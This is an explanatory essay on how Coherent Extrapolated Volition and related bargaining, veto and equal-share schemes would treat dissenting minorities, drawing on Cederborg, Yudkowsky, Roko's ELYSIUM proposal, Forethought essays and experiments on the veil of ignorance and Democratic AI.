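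Nobody knows whether such a person would exist after extrapolation, so Cederborg has not shown that the set of Pareto improvements is empty. But if a designer adopted the rule, one such person among billions would be enough to make the whole project fail. Economists can usually ignore the problem because people who want heretics to burn in hell don't get a veto in debates about taxes or trade.

If there were no Pareto improvements, the AI would do nothing, which would leave the 49 undefended. The designers might be tempted to relax the rule until it allowed the AI to act. Cederborg expects the result would favour fanatics who were only just willing to accept a bribe, much as the cake example favours its fanatic.

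### A parliament with a lottery

Bargaining power weaker than a veto can still force a majority to make concessions. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposes a parliamentary model for a single person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what the person should do. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty*, prefer a version based on proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning.

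In the version for CEV, the delegates represent people instead of theories. Cederborg explains in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that they must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, although it won't. They expect that if they fail to agree, one delegate drawn at random will decide everything, which is the random-dictator baseline. Cederborg has them vote only once, on which successor AI to build, because separate votes could leave the AI preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

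The lottery gives the 49 bargaining power. Suppose both groups stay loyal, so a delegate from the 51 would choose T and a delegate from the 49 would choose the reverse, giving about 2.04 units to each of the 49 and nothing to the 51. Without an agreement, each of the 51 has a 51% chance of getting 1.96 units, and each of the 49 has a 49% chance of getting 2.04. Everyone therefore gets exactly 1 unit on average.

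Most people would rather have 1 unit for certain. If each person's utility is the square root of their share, the gamble gives a member of the 51 an expected utility of 0.71 and a member of the 49 an expected utility of 0.70, while E gives everyone 1. All 100 people therefore prefer E to the gamble.

The delegates might still agree on something other than E. With square-root utilities, the gamble is as good as a guaranteed 0.51 units for each of the 51 and 0.49 units for each of the 49. The 49 could get between 0.49 and 1.51 units each, depending on how well their delegates bargained.

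Small groups have less bargaining power. A lone dissenter facing 99 people would have a 1% chance of taking all 100 units, which is worth no more to her than a guaranteed hundredth of a unit. The others might offer her little more than that amount.

### How 1% could take everything

The lottery also gives power to people who want to hurt others. Cederborg imagines a tiny number of fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Without an agreement, the fanatics' delegates will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise, and everyone else's delegates must act as though that option might win.

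The fanatics would trade a small chance of the worst punishment for near certainty of a lesser one. The other delegates would accept because they fear the small chance more. The lesser punishment could still be terrible if the AI could think of something far worse.

Yudkowsky accepted this objection in a 2023 note added to Arbital's article. He supposes that 1% of the population are trolls who genuinely want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, compared with nothing. If heaven is worth +1 to an ordinary person, nothing is worth 0 and hell is worth −100. Her expected utility without an agreement is then:

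0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

She would be slightly better off with nothing at all, so she would let the trolls have all the resources if they promised not to hurt her. If only 0.5% of people were trolls, the calculation would be:

0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × (−100) = +0.495

She would now refuse any deal that left her with less than about half the value of heaven. The trolls would still have influence far out of proportion to their numbers, but they could no longer demand everything.

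The result also depends on how bad the AI can make hell. The table gives an ordinary person's expected utility without an agreement.

| Share of trolls | Hell 10 times as bad as heaven is good | Hell 100 times as bad | Hell 1,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.89 | −0.01 | −9.01 |
| 0.5% | 0.945 | 0.495 | −4.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.989 | 0.899 | −0.001 |

A value of −9.01 means that she would accept guaranteed suffering about nine times as bad as heaven is good to avoid the lottery. This suffering is Cederborg's lesser punishment. A superintelligent AI might be able to make hell even worse. If hell were eight billion times as bad as heaven is good, a single troll in a world of eight billion people would give the lottery a negative value.

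The problem also arises with harms much milder than extreme torture. A reader of Cederborg's essay suggested a smaller version with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. The sadist has a one in five chance of deciding the outcome, so the other four would rather have no cake than face the lottery if a spanking is more than four times as bad as the cake is good.

Another reader cited a survey in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Respondents may not have meant it, and many might not want this after extrapolation, but far fewer than 16% would be enough to cause trouble.

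### How much would the trolls get?

These calculations show the least that an ordinary person would accept. She might receive more, because the trolls also want to avoid the lottery, which they would probably lose. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to formalise the model, calls it "under-specified". The deal the trolls could get depends on the bargaining rule, which is one of the missing details.

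A bargaining rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950 selects the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the baseline. Suppose 99 ordinary people and one troll are dividing the world's resources. The troll's utility is the fraction it receives, and each ordinary person's utility is the entire remaining fraction. As before, hell is worth −100 to each ordinary person, and the troll gets nothing if someone else wins the lottery.

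If creating hell is worth as much to the troll as owning everything, Nash's rule gives him about 2% of the resources. If it is worth 50 times as much, he gets slightly over half. If it is worth 100 times as much, he gets essentially everything, because he would turn down anything less in favour of his 1% chance of creating hell.

Yudkowsky's claim that the trolls could "steal the entire future" is therefore true of trolls who want hell badly enough, while less committed trolls would settle for much less. Dissenters would still have reason to worry, because the people who most want to hurt others would gain the most power.

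The lottery is less dangerous in Bostrom's original setting. A person might find both utilitarianism and Kantian ethics plausible, but it would be surprising if she also believed in a theory whose aim was to thwart the others. Billions of people, by contrast, almost certainly include some who want to make others suffer.

Yudkowsky concluded that the random-dictator baseline should be abandoned. He added that anyone who might miss this problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliable enough to implement CEV.

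### Taking hell off the table

The designers could drop the lottery and let the delegates bargain knowing that a majority will decide. The AI would not have to tell threats from sincere wishes, because a small group of trolls would have no leverage. But the 49 would have none either, so a solid majority could do whatever it liked, as under the Condorcet criterion.

Another repair keeps the lottery but lets the delegates choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without the AI. This rules out hell, since its victims would be worse off. A bluff would achieve nothing if the AI could see what people really wanted, but sincere wishes would still count in full, so Bob's horror at an AI that spares heretics would carry as much weight as Dave's objection to being punished. The AI might again have no options.

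Leaving difficult people out of the calculation would be dangerous for anyone the AI didn't count. In one of Cederborg's examples, the AI considers only two people. One wants to hurt heretics, a group he thinks includes half of humanity. The other is an altruist who wants people to have the best lives possible. The AI can satisfy both by making the heretics' lives much worse and everyone else's much better, as long as the altruist thinks life has improved overall.

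A more promising repair changes the baseline so that nobody may harm anybody if bargaining fails. A troll who won the lottery could then keep all the resources for himself but could not create hell. If 1% of people were trolls, an ordinary person's expected utility without an agreement would rise from −0.01 to 0.99. The AI would not need to know whether the troll was bluffing, only what counted as harm.

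Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, calls the boundaries of living things a missing concept in bargaining theory. He has also suggested treating people as having, in effect, already agreed to respect these boundaries. Cederborg objects that Gregg and Jeff would never agree to leave heretics alone. The designers could impose the rule anyway, but they could not then claim that everyone had consented.

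The designers would also have to decide whether taking all the resources counts as harm. If it doesn't, the baseline does nothing for the 49 beyond what the lottery already did, because neither group was threatening to hurt the other. The 49's share could still be anything from 0.49 to 1.51 units. If it does count, the designers have to divide the stock in advance, just as they would by giving everyone a right to one unit.

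Cederborg suggests removing some wishes from the negotiation instead. Under his rule, the AI would consider a preference about Steve only if it showed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The fanatics' wish to hurt him would usually fail both tests, so their delegates could not use it to demand concessions, whether sincere or bluffing.

This rule's weakness is that passing either test is enough. An inquisitor who wants Steve punished for the good of his soul could claim concern for his well-being, and Steve's disapproval would not matter. Requiring Steve's approval in every case would close this gap, but it might stop his relatives from getting him help when he was too ill to see that he needed it.

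### Ignoring threats

Game theorists have long studied how people gain an advantage by threatening to hurt each other. In 1953, Nash extended his bargaining theory to cases in which each side first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail. These threats determine the baseline for the bargaining, so a threat can get one side a better deal even if that side never carries it out.

Suppose the 51 and the 49 bargain as two groups. Each group would have 40 units without an agreement, and the two could share 100 if they cooperated. If both groups value every unit equally, Nash's rule splits the gain of 20 evenly, so each group gets 50.

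Now suppose the 51 can commit to destroying 20 of the other group's units if the talks fail, losing 5 of their own in the process. The baseline becomes 35 units for the 51 and 20 for the 49. Cooperation now adds 45 units, and splitting them evenly gives the 51 a total of 57.5 and the 49 a total of 42.5. The 51 gain 7.5 units from the threat without carrying it out.

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, have discussed an alternative called the ROSE value, which aims to resist threats. The general idea is that people should gain nothing by threatening harm that they would inflict only for leverage. The 51 would lose 5 units by attacking, so if they care only about resources, they would have no reason to attack except for leverage. A rule that ignored such threats would keep the original baseline and give each group 50 units.

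This would help the 49 against a greedy majority, but the trolls in Yudkowsky's example aren't making a threat in this sense. A troll who won the lottery would create hell even if there were nobody to bargain with, because he wants hell. A bargaining rule that ignores threats but respects sincere wishes would therefore leave an ordinary person's expected utility without an agreement at −0.01.

An AI that could read minds might tell a greedy person who is bluffing from a sincere troll by working out what each would do if nobody else would ever find out. The greedy person would take the resources and hurt nobody, while the troll would still choose hell. The parliamentary model could exclude bluffing more simply if the designers built delegates that never made tactical threats, but it would still be vulnerable to sincere trolls.

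An AI that made concessions to sincere hatred but not to bluffing would also create a bad incentive. People who expected it to extrapolate their volition would have a reason to cultivate a real grudge, or to raise their children to hold one. Extrapolation might remove the grudge of someone who remembered adopting it as a tactic, but it would be less likely to change his children, who had never thought of it as a tactic.

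## Would a guaranteed share of resources protect dissenters?

What people can get by bargaining depends on what they would have without an agreement. A designer could set that fallback in advance by giving everyone an equal share of the resources and letting them trade. In the example with 100 units, that means starting from option E. The 49 could then keep their units without skilful delegates, even if the 51 voted to take them.

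### Equal shares and trade

Equal division is most appealing when there is a great deal to divide. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that humanity could settle about 4 billion galaxies, or half a galaxy for each of eight billion people. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, mentions a possible gain of a billion times the energy that Earth receives from the sun. Someone who wants a long, comfortable life among friends would need only a tiny part of half a galaxy, so she would lose little by accepting an equal share instead of fighting for a larger one.

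Trade can improve on equal division when people want different things. Suppose half of the stock is stars and half is planets, and each person gets half a unit of each. Someone who cares only about stars could swap her planets for the stars of someone who cares only about planets, and both would have a full unit of what they want. Nobody has to accept a trade, so a person who judges her trades well should do at least as well as under equal division, unless other people's trades harm her.

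Trade could also undo the equality. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, an online post, objects to a scenario in which some people buy up others' galaxies and leave a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by 2026 standards. That scenario starts from the wealth people had before advanced AI, but people who sold equal shares could end up in the same position. A designer could make part of each share unsellable. This would protect a dissenter from a bad bargain, but it would also prevent some trades she would never regret.

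Someone also has to enforce the shares. *on owning galaxies* criticises the belief that property rights will survive the arrival of superintelligence. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that two perfectly informed states should always prefer a settlement to a war, with terms that roughly match each side's chance of winning. If the 51 had a 90% chance of winning a fight over the stock, such a settlement would leave the 49 with about 10 units, or 0.2 each. To keep all 49 units, they would need the AI to defend their claim.

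### What makes a division fair?

A division among n people is proportional if each person thinks her own share is worth at least 1/n of the whole. It is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. If the AI divides everything and each person values a share as the sum of its parts, an envy-free division is also proportional. This is because if Ann values no share above her own, hers must be worth at least the average to her, which is 1/n of the whole.

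With three or more people, a fair share doesn't rule out envy. Ann may think her share is worth a third of the whole, Ben's a half and Carl's a sixth. She has her fair third but still envies Ben.

E is both proportional and envy-free, and T is neither. But a guarantee for each individual can be too weak when the AI spends resources on things that people share. Suppose it spends the 100 units on festivals that anyone can attend, and the 51 enjoy one kind while the 49 enjoy only another. Spending one unit on the 49's festivals would give each of them a hundredth of what she would get if the AI spent all 100 units on them, because all 49 enjoy the same unit. The AI could spend the other 99 units on the majority's festivals and the division would still be proportional.

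The core is a stricter standard. A division is in the core if no group could take its own fraction of the resources and use it to make all its members better off. The 49 could spend 49 units on their own festivals, so the AI must spend at least that much on those festivals, and the 51 can claim 51 units in the same way.

When the AI hands out units for private use, T is not in the core, because the 49 have nothing under T and could have 1 unit each with 49 units. E is in the core, because a group of k people with k units can't give every member more than 1 unit.

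This assumes that people care only about their own resources. If the 51 are cruel, they could use 5 of their 51 units to hurt the 49 and keep the other 46. Each of the 51 would give up about a tenth of a unit. If they valued the suffering more than that, they would all be better off than under E, so E would no longer be in the core. A designer who wants to protect dissenters must therefore limit what a group may do with its fraction.

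Equal shares of resources don't give people equal power to affect each other. If a unit of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, as in the troll example in Arbital's article, one hostile person among 100 could do more harm with one unit than the other 99 could do good with theirs.

### Multiplying utilities

In many standard cases, an AI can find a division in the core by choosing the option with the largest product of everyone's utilities. This is Nash's bargaining rule with a baseline in which nobody has anything. If people care only about their own units, T's product is zero because the 49 have zero utility, and E's product is the largest.

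In the festival example, maximizing the product of utilities gives a different split from maximizing their sum. Suppose the AI spends s units on the majority's festivals and t on the minority's, and each person's utility is the amount spent on the kind she enjoys. The sum of utilities is 51s + 49t, which is largest when the majority's festivals get all 100 units. The product is s⁵¹ × t⁴⁹, which is largest when s is 51 and t is 49.

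The division that maximizes the product of everyone's utilities is in the core whenever resources can be divided finely and each person's utility is the sum of what she gets from each part. No small shift from this division towards another can raise the product. So if the AI takes the ratio of each person's utility under any other division to her utility under this one, the ratios for 100 people add up to at most 100.

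Now suppose the 49 could all do better with 49 units. With the whole stock, they could multiply everything they had by 100/49. Each of their 49 ratios would then exceed 100/49, so the total would exceed 100, which is impossible.

Multiplying utilities also avoids the need for a common scale. If Bob's utilities were all a million times larger, every option's product would be a million times larger, and the AI would make the same choice. But the AI still needs a zero point for each person. If Bob considers every available option worse than his zero point, his utilities are all negative and the rule doesn't work. The designers then face the same problem as before, that no agreement would make some people better off.

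Even mild dislike reduces a dissenter's share under this rule. Suppose one dissenter faces 99 people who value their own units and also each gain 0.01 utility for every unit by which she falls short of an equal share, which is 1 unit. Maximising the product of everyone's utilities leaves her with about 0.51 units. If the others gain 0.1 instead, she keeps only about 0.10. Maximising the sum of utilities would leave her with nothing in either case, while a fixed equal share would leave her with 1 unit however much the others disliked her.

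### A share of the vetoes

Some choices are between separate options rather than amounts. For these, Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, proposed giving each group a share of the vetoes. If there are m options, a group of t people out of n can block this many:

⌈m × t ÷ n⌉ − 1

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With ten options, the 49 can block 4 and the 51 can block 5, which leaves at least one. As Dong and colleagues report, Moulin showed that if groups have more than a proportional share of the blocking power, sometimes no options are left.

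*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example in which 60 people prefer *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, while 40 prefer *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. A majority vote selects *a*, the worst option for the 40. Under the proportional veto, each group can block one option. The 40 block *a* and the 60 block *c*, so *b* is left.

The rule works badly when the options are E, T and P. The 51 and the 49 can again block one option each, which leaves T. The 51 block E, which is their worst option whether they are greedy or cruel. The 49 block P, because getting nothing and being hurt is worse than just getting nothing.

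If the third option had been the reverse of T, with the 49 taking everything, the 49 would have blocked T and the 51 would have blocked the reverse, leaving E. The 49 can therefore lose their protection when someone adds an option that is worse for them than T.

The same problem arises with longer lists. Suppose five of ten options are variants of the same persecution, the other five are harmless, and the 51 prefer every variant to every harmless option. The 51 can block all five harmless options, but the 49 can block only four of the variants, so the persecution goes ahead in whichever form the 49 find least bad. Smaller groups have less protection, since a group needs more than a tenth of the population to block even one of ten options.

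In one version by Dong and colleagues, people can't join in blocking an option they consider acceptable. E would then survive if the 51 preferred T but found E acceptable. But T would also survive, so someone would still have to choose between them, and a majority vote would choose T.

### How should an AI count options?

A superintelligent AI could think of a huge number of options, many of them nearly identical, so it would need a defensible way to count them. When the options form a continuous range, Dong and colleagues measure them by volume. Suppose the AI is deciding how many of the 100 units go to the 49 as a group, and it weights the range from 0 to 100 evenly. The 49 can block every division that gives them less than 49 units, and the 51 can block every division that gives the 49 more than that. The only division left gives the 49 exactly 49 units, which is E if each group divides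 its units equally.

This result depends on how the AI counts the options. If it also counted all the ways people could use their units, it might find that more than half of the options gave the 49 fewer than 10 units. The 49 couldn't block all of those options, so they would end up with fewer than 10.

The AI could merge similar options. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes a standard requirement, independence of clones, that adding many similar options must not affect the result. If the AI merged the five variants of persecution, six options would remain and the 49 could block two, enough to stop the persecution. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) extends Moulin's rule to unequal weights, so a designer could instead count each variant as a fifth of an option.

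Merging similar options can take away a minority's protection. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a language model produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If the AI counts all 100 statements separately, any group of more than 1% of the population can block the insult. If it merges the neutral statements because voters see them as interchangeable, only two options remain, and no minority can block either.

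Chooi and colleagues therefore weight options by probability, such as how often a particular model would produce each one. A group can block an option if the options it prefers to that one have a combined probability of more than 1 minus the group's share of the population, plus a small tolerance. The choice of probabilities determines how much each group can block, so the paper says the probabilities must be broadly acceptable to the voters.

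One of the paper's suggestions is to pick people at random and have a language model answer from their perspective. This could leave the 49 with no protection. If each of the 51 proposed T and each of the 49 proposed the reverse, T would have a probability of 51%, which is more than the 49 could block. With a tolerance close to zero, T would be the only option left.

The tolerance allows an AI to work with a sample of the options. The AI repeatedly picks a random person and removes the option that person likes least, until one is left. For a tolerance of 5% and 95% confidence, the paper's formula requires a sample of about 48,000 options, however many people there are.

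But a group smaller than the tolerance can't block anything. The number of sampled options required grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, and Chooi and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can do much better. Protecting a single person among eight billion would therefore take more than 10²⁰ options.

### Separate utopias

Another approach is to leave as little as possible to collective choice. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024) suggests giving people separate utopias. The name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". An AI advocate would represent each person's extrapolated volition and build a utopia for her. People who wanted to live together could pool their resources.

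A few rules would apply everywhere. They would forbid unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoyed it, and prevent people from using their utopias as weapons. Any newly created mind would have to consent enthusiastically to its creation.

Roko argues that separation reduces the need for police, because most human conflicts arise between people who live close together. He also suggests a "cosmic block", which would let a person stop other utopias from knowing about her, except through specified tests, such as one for whether torture is taking place.

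Later discussion revealed that the block might also delete a person from other people's memories. Cederborg objected that this would require deleting every conversation about that person too. If a woman who had left a sect blocked everyone in it, her former friends and relatives would lose some of their own memories, and the AI would have to extrapolate their volitions without them. Cederborg also objected more generally that clever advocates would find gaps in any ground rules that humans wrote.

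### Paying to stop other people

People may still hate what others do in their own utopias. Roko suggests that if one person spends resources on a computation, someone else could prevent it by giving up an equal amount, with both amounts lost. A person horrified by a neighbour's project would then have less reason to attack the whole system. Both sides would also have a reason to negotiate, because otherwise both lose resources.

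Cederborg replied that a majority could use this mechanism to ruin a minority. Suppose 100 people have 1 unit each, and 55 of them want to ruin the other 45. They can spend 45 units to cancel the minority's 45, and Cederborg points out that they could then use their remaining 10 to hurt the minority. Similarly, 10 people with modest needs could kill 9 people they disliked by cancelling the computations that keep them alive.

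| Majority | Minority | Units destroyed | What each majority member has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 98 | 0.04 |
| 55 | 45 | 90 | 0.18 |
| 75 | 25 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 10 | 20 | 0.89 |
| 99 | 1 | 2 | 0.99 |

A purely greedy majority would never spend its resources to ruin a minority, because that would make its own members poorer. The danger comes from people who need little and dislike others strongly, and it grows when resources are abundant. If 100 people each started with half a galaxy, a majority of 55 could ruin the other 45 and still have about a tenth of a galaxy each. Smaller minorities take fewer resources to ruin, and to ruin a lone dissenter, the other 99 people would each give up only about 1% of their resources.

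Roko answered that the system would have to prevent threats, just as most countries outlaw protection rackets. Preventing threats would stop people who only wanted leverage, but Cederborg's majority would be happy to carry out its threats. Roko also argued that a majority this hostile would use its resources to stop anyone from building a version of ELYSIUM that restrained it.

Cederborg replied that the majority might prefer to be unrestrained without caring enough to take that risk. He added that people living before the AI exists would be less well coordinated than their future advocates. In this exchange, he introduced the term "Minority Protection Rule" for a rule that stops the majority from hurting the minority.

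A designer could protect part of each share from cancellation. If half of each person's unit were exempt, the majority of 55 could cancel only 22.5 of the minority's 45 units. But people could use the exempt half for things that horrified their neighbours, so the designer would still need rules about what nobody may do.

### Wishes about the whole world

A guaranteed share can't satisfy a person's wishes about what others do with theirs. Someone who wants no animal to suffer anywhere gets little from a peaceful half galaxy if her neighbour fills his with cruelty. She could give him part of her share to stop, but then other people would have a reason to threaten cruelty in the hope of getting the same. Roko expects people to haggle over what rights they have in each other's utopias, and says he has no fully satisfactory solution.

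Shared goals can also be hard to achieve when everyone controls their own resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a hypothetical million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can use their galaxy to simulate copies of themselves or to create something that everyone values. Making copies is better for each owner individually, but everyone is better off if they all create the shared good instead.

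Suppose in the example, a unit spent on oneself is worth 1 to its owner, while a unit spent on the shared good is worth 0.02 to each person who values it. Nobody would contribute alone, but if all 100 people valued the good and contributed, each would get 2. If only the 51 valued it, they could agree to fund it themselves and get 1.02 each without taking anything from the 49. If only the 49 valued it, the same agreement would give them 0.98 each, so they would do better to spend their units on themselves. Equal shares can leave a smaller group unable to pursue its common cause, even though nobody has harmed it.

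Forethought tentatively concludes that distributing power relatively widely is better, because it allows more gains from trade and makes it easier for people to fund such goods together.

The majority might still restrict what people do with their shares. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a tyrannical majority could ban trade or the most valuable goods. It compares this to most rich countries criminalising MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might consider among the best things money can buy. A dissenter could own half a galaxy and still be forbidden to practise her religion there, so a share of resources alone would not give her the protection she needs.

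### People who don't exist yet

ELYSIUM would let people create new minds, who would need protection from their creators. Roko expects that most people with enough resources would want a utopia full of other people, with themselves at the top. In his example, a man creates companions who agree to live in his harem. They might have had better lives elsewhere, but a ban on creating them would deprive them of lives they would have enjoyed. Roko suggests relying on informed consent, perhaps with a test of how much of a person's existence is miserable, but the man's advocate could design minds that would consent.

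Giving each new mind an equal share would reward people for creating supporters. If 100 people split 100 units equally and one of them made 100 loyal copies of himself, he and his copies would hold 101 of the 200 shares, or 50.5 units. If creators had to provide the shares from their own, someone with 1 unit could create 100 people and leave each with less than a hundredth of a unit. A designer could require a minimum share for each new person, which would limit how many people a creator could make.

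A similar question arises about children. Roko quotes a proposal from the writer Scott Alexander's essay on Archipelago, an imaginary world of many separate communities. Under the proposal, a central government makes sure that every child learns about the other communities and knows how to leave. Alexander calls this a practical solution rather than a perfect one. A child who left a strict sect would also need a share of resources to live on, one that her parents couldn't spend or withhold.

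### Wants that grow with resources

Equal shares work much better for people with modest wants than for people who would always use more resources. Suppose 90 of the 100 people want only a comfortable life, which takes a tenth of a unit each, while the other 10 want to create as many happy beings as possible. Equal division gives the 90 everything they want and leaves them with 81 units they don't need. The other 10 can create only a tenth as many happy beings as they could with the whole stock.

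The 10 could try to buy the spare units, but the 90 already have the lives they want, so the 10 would have to offer something else. They might promise to avoid a practice the 90 find immoral, or agree to create the kinds of happy beings the 90 prefer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes this kind of trade, combined with partial agreement about ethics, as the most likely route to a mostly great future.

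Such trades can be hard to enforce over long distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* gives the example of Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. From a distance, a computer running hedonium probably looks much like one running copies of Earl, so neither could easily tell whether the other had kept his word. An AI that enforced everyone's shares could check for them, but only if they let it inspect what they were running.

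## What do experiments with people and with present AI systems show?

Nobody can extrapolate a person's volition, so no experiment has tested CEV, but researchers have tested parts of the problem. In some experiments, people choose a rule for dividing income before they know their own place in the distribution. This can stand in for the moment when someone picks the rules for everyone. In others, an AI learns to divide money to win votes, which resembles an AI distributing resources as a majority likes. Experiments with language models that learn from many people's preferences, or help a divided group agree, show how a rule for combining opinions treats the minority. The participants in all these experiments acted on their present wishes, and few had much to lose.

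### Choosing a rule before knowing your place

The philosopher John Rawls argued that fair principles are the ones people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance". *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that people behind the veil don't know their own or anyone else's status, race, gender, wealth, abilities or temperament. Rawls predicted that they would choose the difference principle, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Harsanyi, who wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, predicted that they would maximise the overall return.

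Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested Rawls's prediction on groups that had to agree on a principle for distributing income before members learned their own positions. The groups could agree, as Rawls predicted, but they did not choose the principle he expected. They overwhelmingly favoured maximising average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum income. Frohlich and colleagues concluded that people care about the worst-off person but also about what everyone else stands to gain.

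A floor is a guaranteed share, and the higher it is, the better it protects dissenters. In the example with 100 units, a floor of 0.2 units each would rule out T and P, which leave the 49 with nothing. But the 51 could still take about 1.77 units each. Maximising the average would not stop them, because every division that wastes nothing has the same average, 1 unit. The difference principle would require E. So the rule these groups preferred would save the 49 from destitution but let the majority take most of the stock.

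*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, whose fields ranged from sparse to dense, and chose a principle for an AI assistant to follow. One principle was to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with dense fields, and the other was to help the most disadvantaged players. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, while a control group already knew. The other three players were bots, although most participants believed they were human.

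In the second study, which had 890 participants, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 2.6 times as high behind the veil as in the control group. They were 2.2 times as high in the third, where 891 people played a real-time version. The odds ratio in the first study was much larger, at 9.3, but that study had only 239 participants and the 95% confidence interval was 2.7 to 37.6. The effect persisted in the fourth study, where participants were told that they were playing with bots.

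The effect disappeared in the fifth experiment, which labeled the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them and showed only charts of the outcomes. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that without verbal descriptions, people may be less likely to do the kind of moral reasoning that changes their choice. But participants behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often than the control group. Participants may instead have taken the phrase "most disadvantaged" as a hint about which answer was respectable. A designer who used such a vote to justify a minority protection rule would need to know which explanation was right.

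None of the five studies offered a floor as an option, so they can't show whether people would still prefer one to the difference principle. Someone who wanted a floor had to choose between the two principles on offer, and helping the disadvantaged was probably the closer match.

### Is ignorance like extrapolation?

Extrapolation adds knowledge, so afterwards each of the 51 would know that she was in the majority and exactly what T would give her. In that respect, the control group, whose members knew their fields, is a better model of a CEV than the group behind the veil, whose members did not.

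Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether choices made behind the veil would last. After the harvest, they randomly assigned participants to new fields and asked them to choose again, this time with full knowledge. In the second study, among people who had first chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now gain by switching, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among people who had first chosen to maximise the harvest but would now gain by switching, the figures were 29% and 33%.

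If real majorities behaved this way, dissenters would be safer than the example suggests. Suppose all 51 people in the majority chose E behind a veil and 66% of them stuck to it afterwards. About 34 of them would vote with the 49, and T would lose by 83 to 17. A lone dissenter facing 99 people would also be protected if 66% of them stuck to E. If only 30% did, as in the control group, she would lose by about 69 to 31.

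However, the second choice was hypothetical, and the harvesting bonus was at most £1.50. It is easier to turn down a little money than nearly twice as many resources for life.

The participants' reasons for choosing a rule also matter, especially for very small minorities. A purely selfish person behind a veil of ignorance would pick the rule with the highest expected utility for herself. That amounts to adding up everyone's utilities, so it would protect a lone dissenter just as poorly.

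But selfish caution doesn't seem to be the main reason people chose to help the disadvantaged. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk for 6.5%. People who want to be fair might protect a lone dissenter even if they are very unlikely to be her. These studies had only four positions, so they didn't test whether people would protect someone who was one in a hundred or one in eight billion.

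The disadvantaged players were also only unlucky. Nobody had a reason to hate them or to think they deserved their sparse fields, whereas the experiments on spite suggest that people treat gains they consider undeserved quite differently. The studies hid a participant's field but not her religion or moral convictions. Someone who believed that heretics should get nothing could still have believed it behind that veil, and CEV would remove the belief only if it didn't survive extrapolation.

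### An AI that learned to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to divide money in a way that people would vote for. In each round of a four-player game, one player received ten coins and the other three each received an equal number, between two and ten. Players could keep their coins or pay them into a fund, which grew by 60% before a redistribution scheme shared it out.

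Training the AI on live players would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people. The AI learned which schemes the networks would vote for. New human players then tried its scheme and a rival scheme, and voted on which to play again. The first three experiments had 4,776 participants in total.

The AI's scheme competed against three others. The table shows what each scheme would pay the players if they started with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins and contributed everything.

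| Scheme | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the fund | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Own contribution plus 60% | 16 | 3.2 |
| Shares based on the fraction of one's coins contributed | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Unlike the first scheme, the third pays less to people who hold back. The AI's scheme was closest to the third, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It therefore helped players who started with little and contributed, at the rich player's expense.

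The AI's scheme won 66.2% of the votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the second scheme and 54.5% against the third. When the starting amounts were most unequal, it won 47.4% against the third, which was not reliably different from an even split.

The rich player was the minority in this game. Koster and colleagues also trained another version of the AI with simulated players who cared only about their own returns. When the players started with unequal amounts, this version learned to neglect the rich player and pay mainly the other three, much as T favours the 51. But real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left all four players worse off. Of the 736 people who tried both versions, 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitations of human players.

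The majority thus had a selfish reason to treat the minority decently, because it wanted the rich player's coins. *Deep mechanism design*, a later paper on the same game, explains that a scheme that pays the rich player too much is unpopular with the majority, while one that pays him too little discourages him from contributing. The 49 have no such leverage, because the stock of 100 units stays the same size whether or not they cooperate. An AI that learned to win the votes of the 51 would therefore have no reason to stop short of T.

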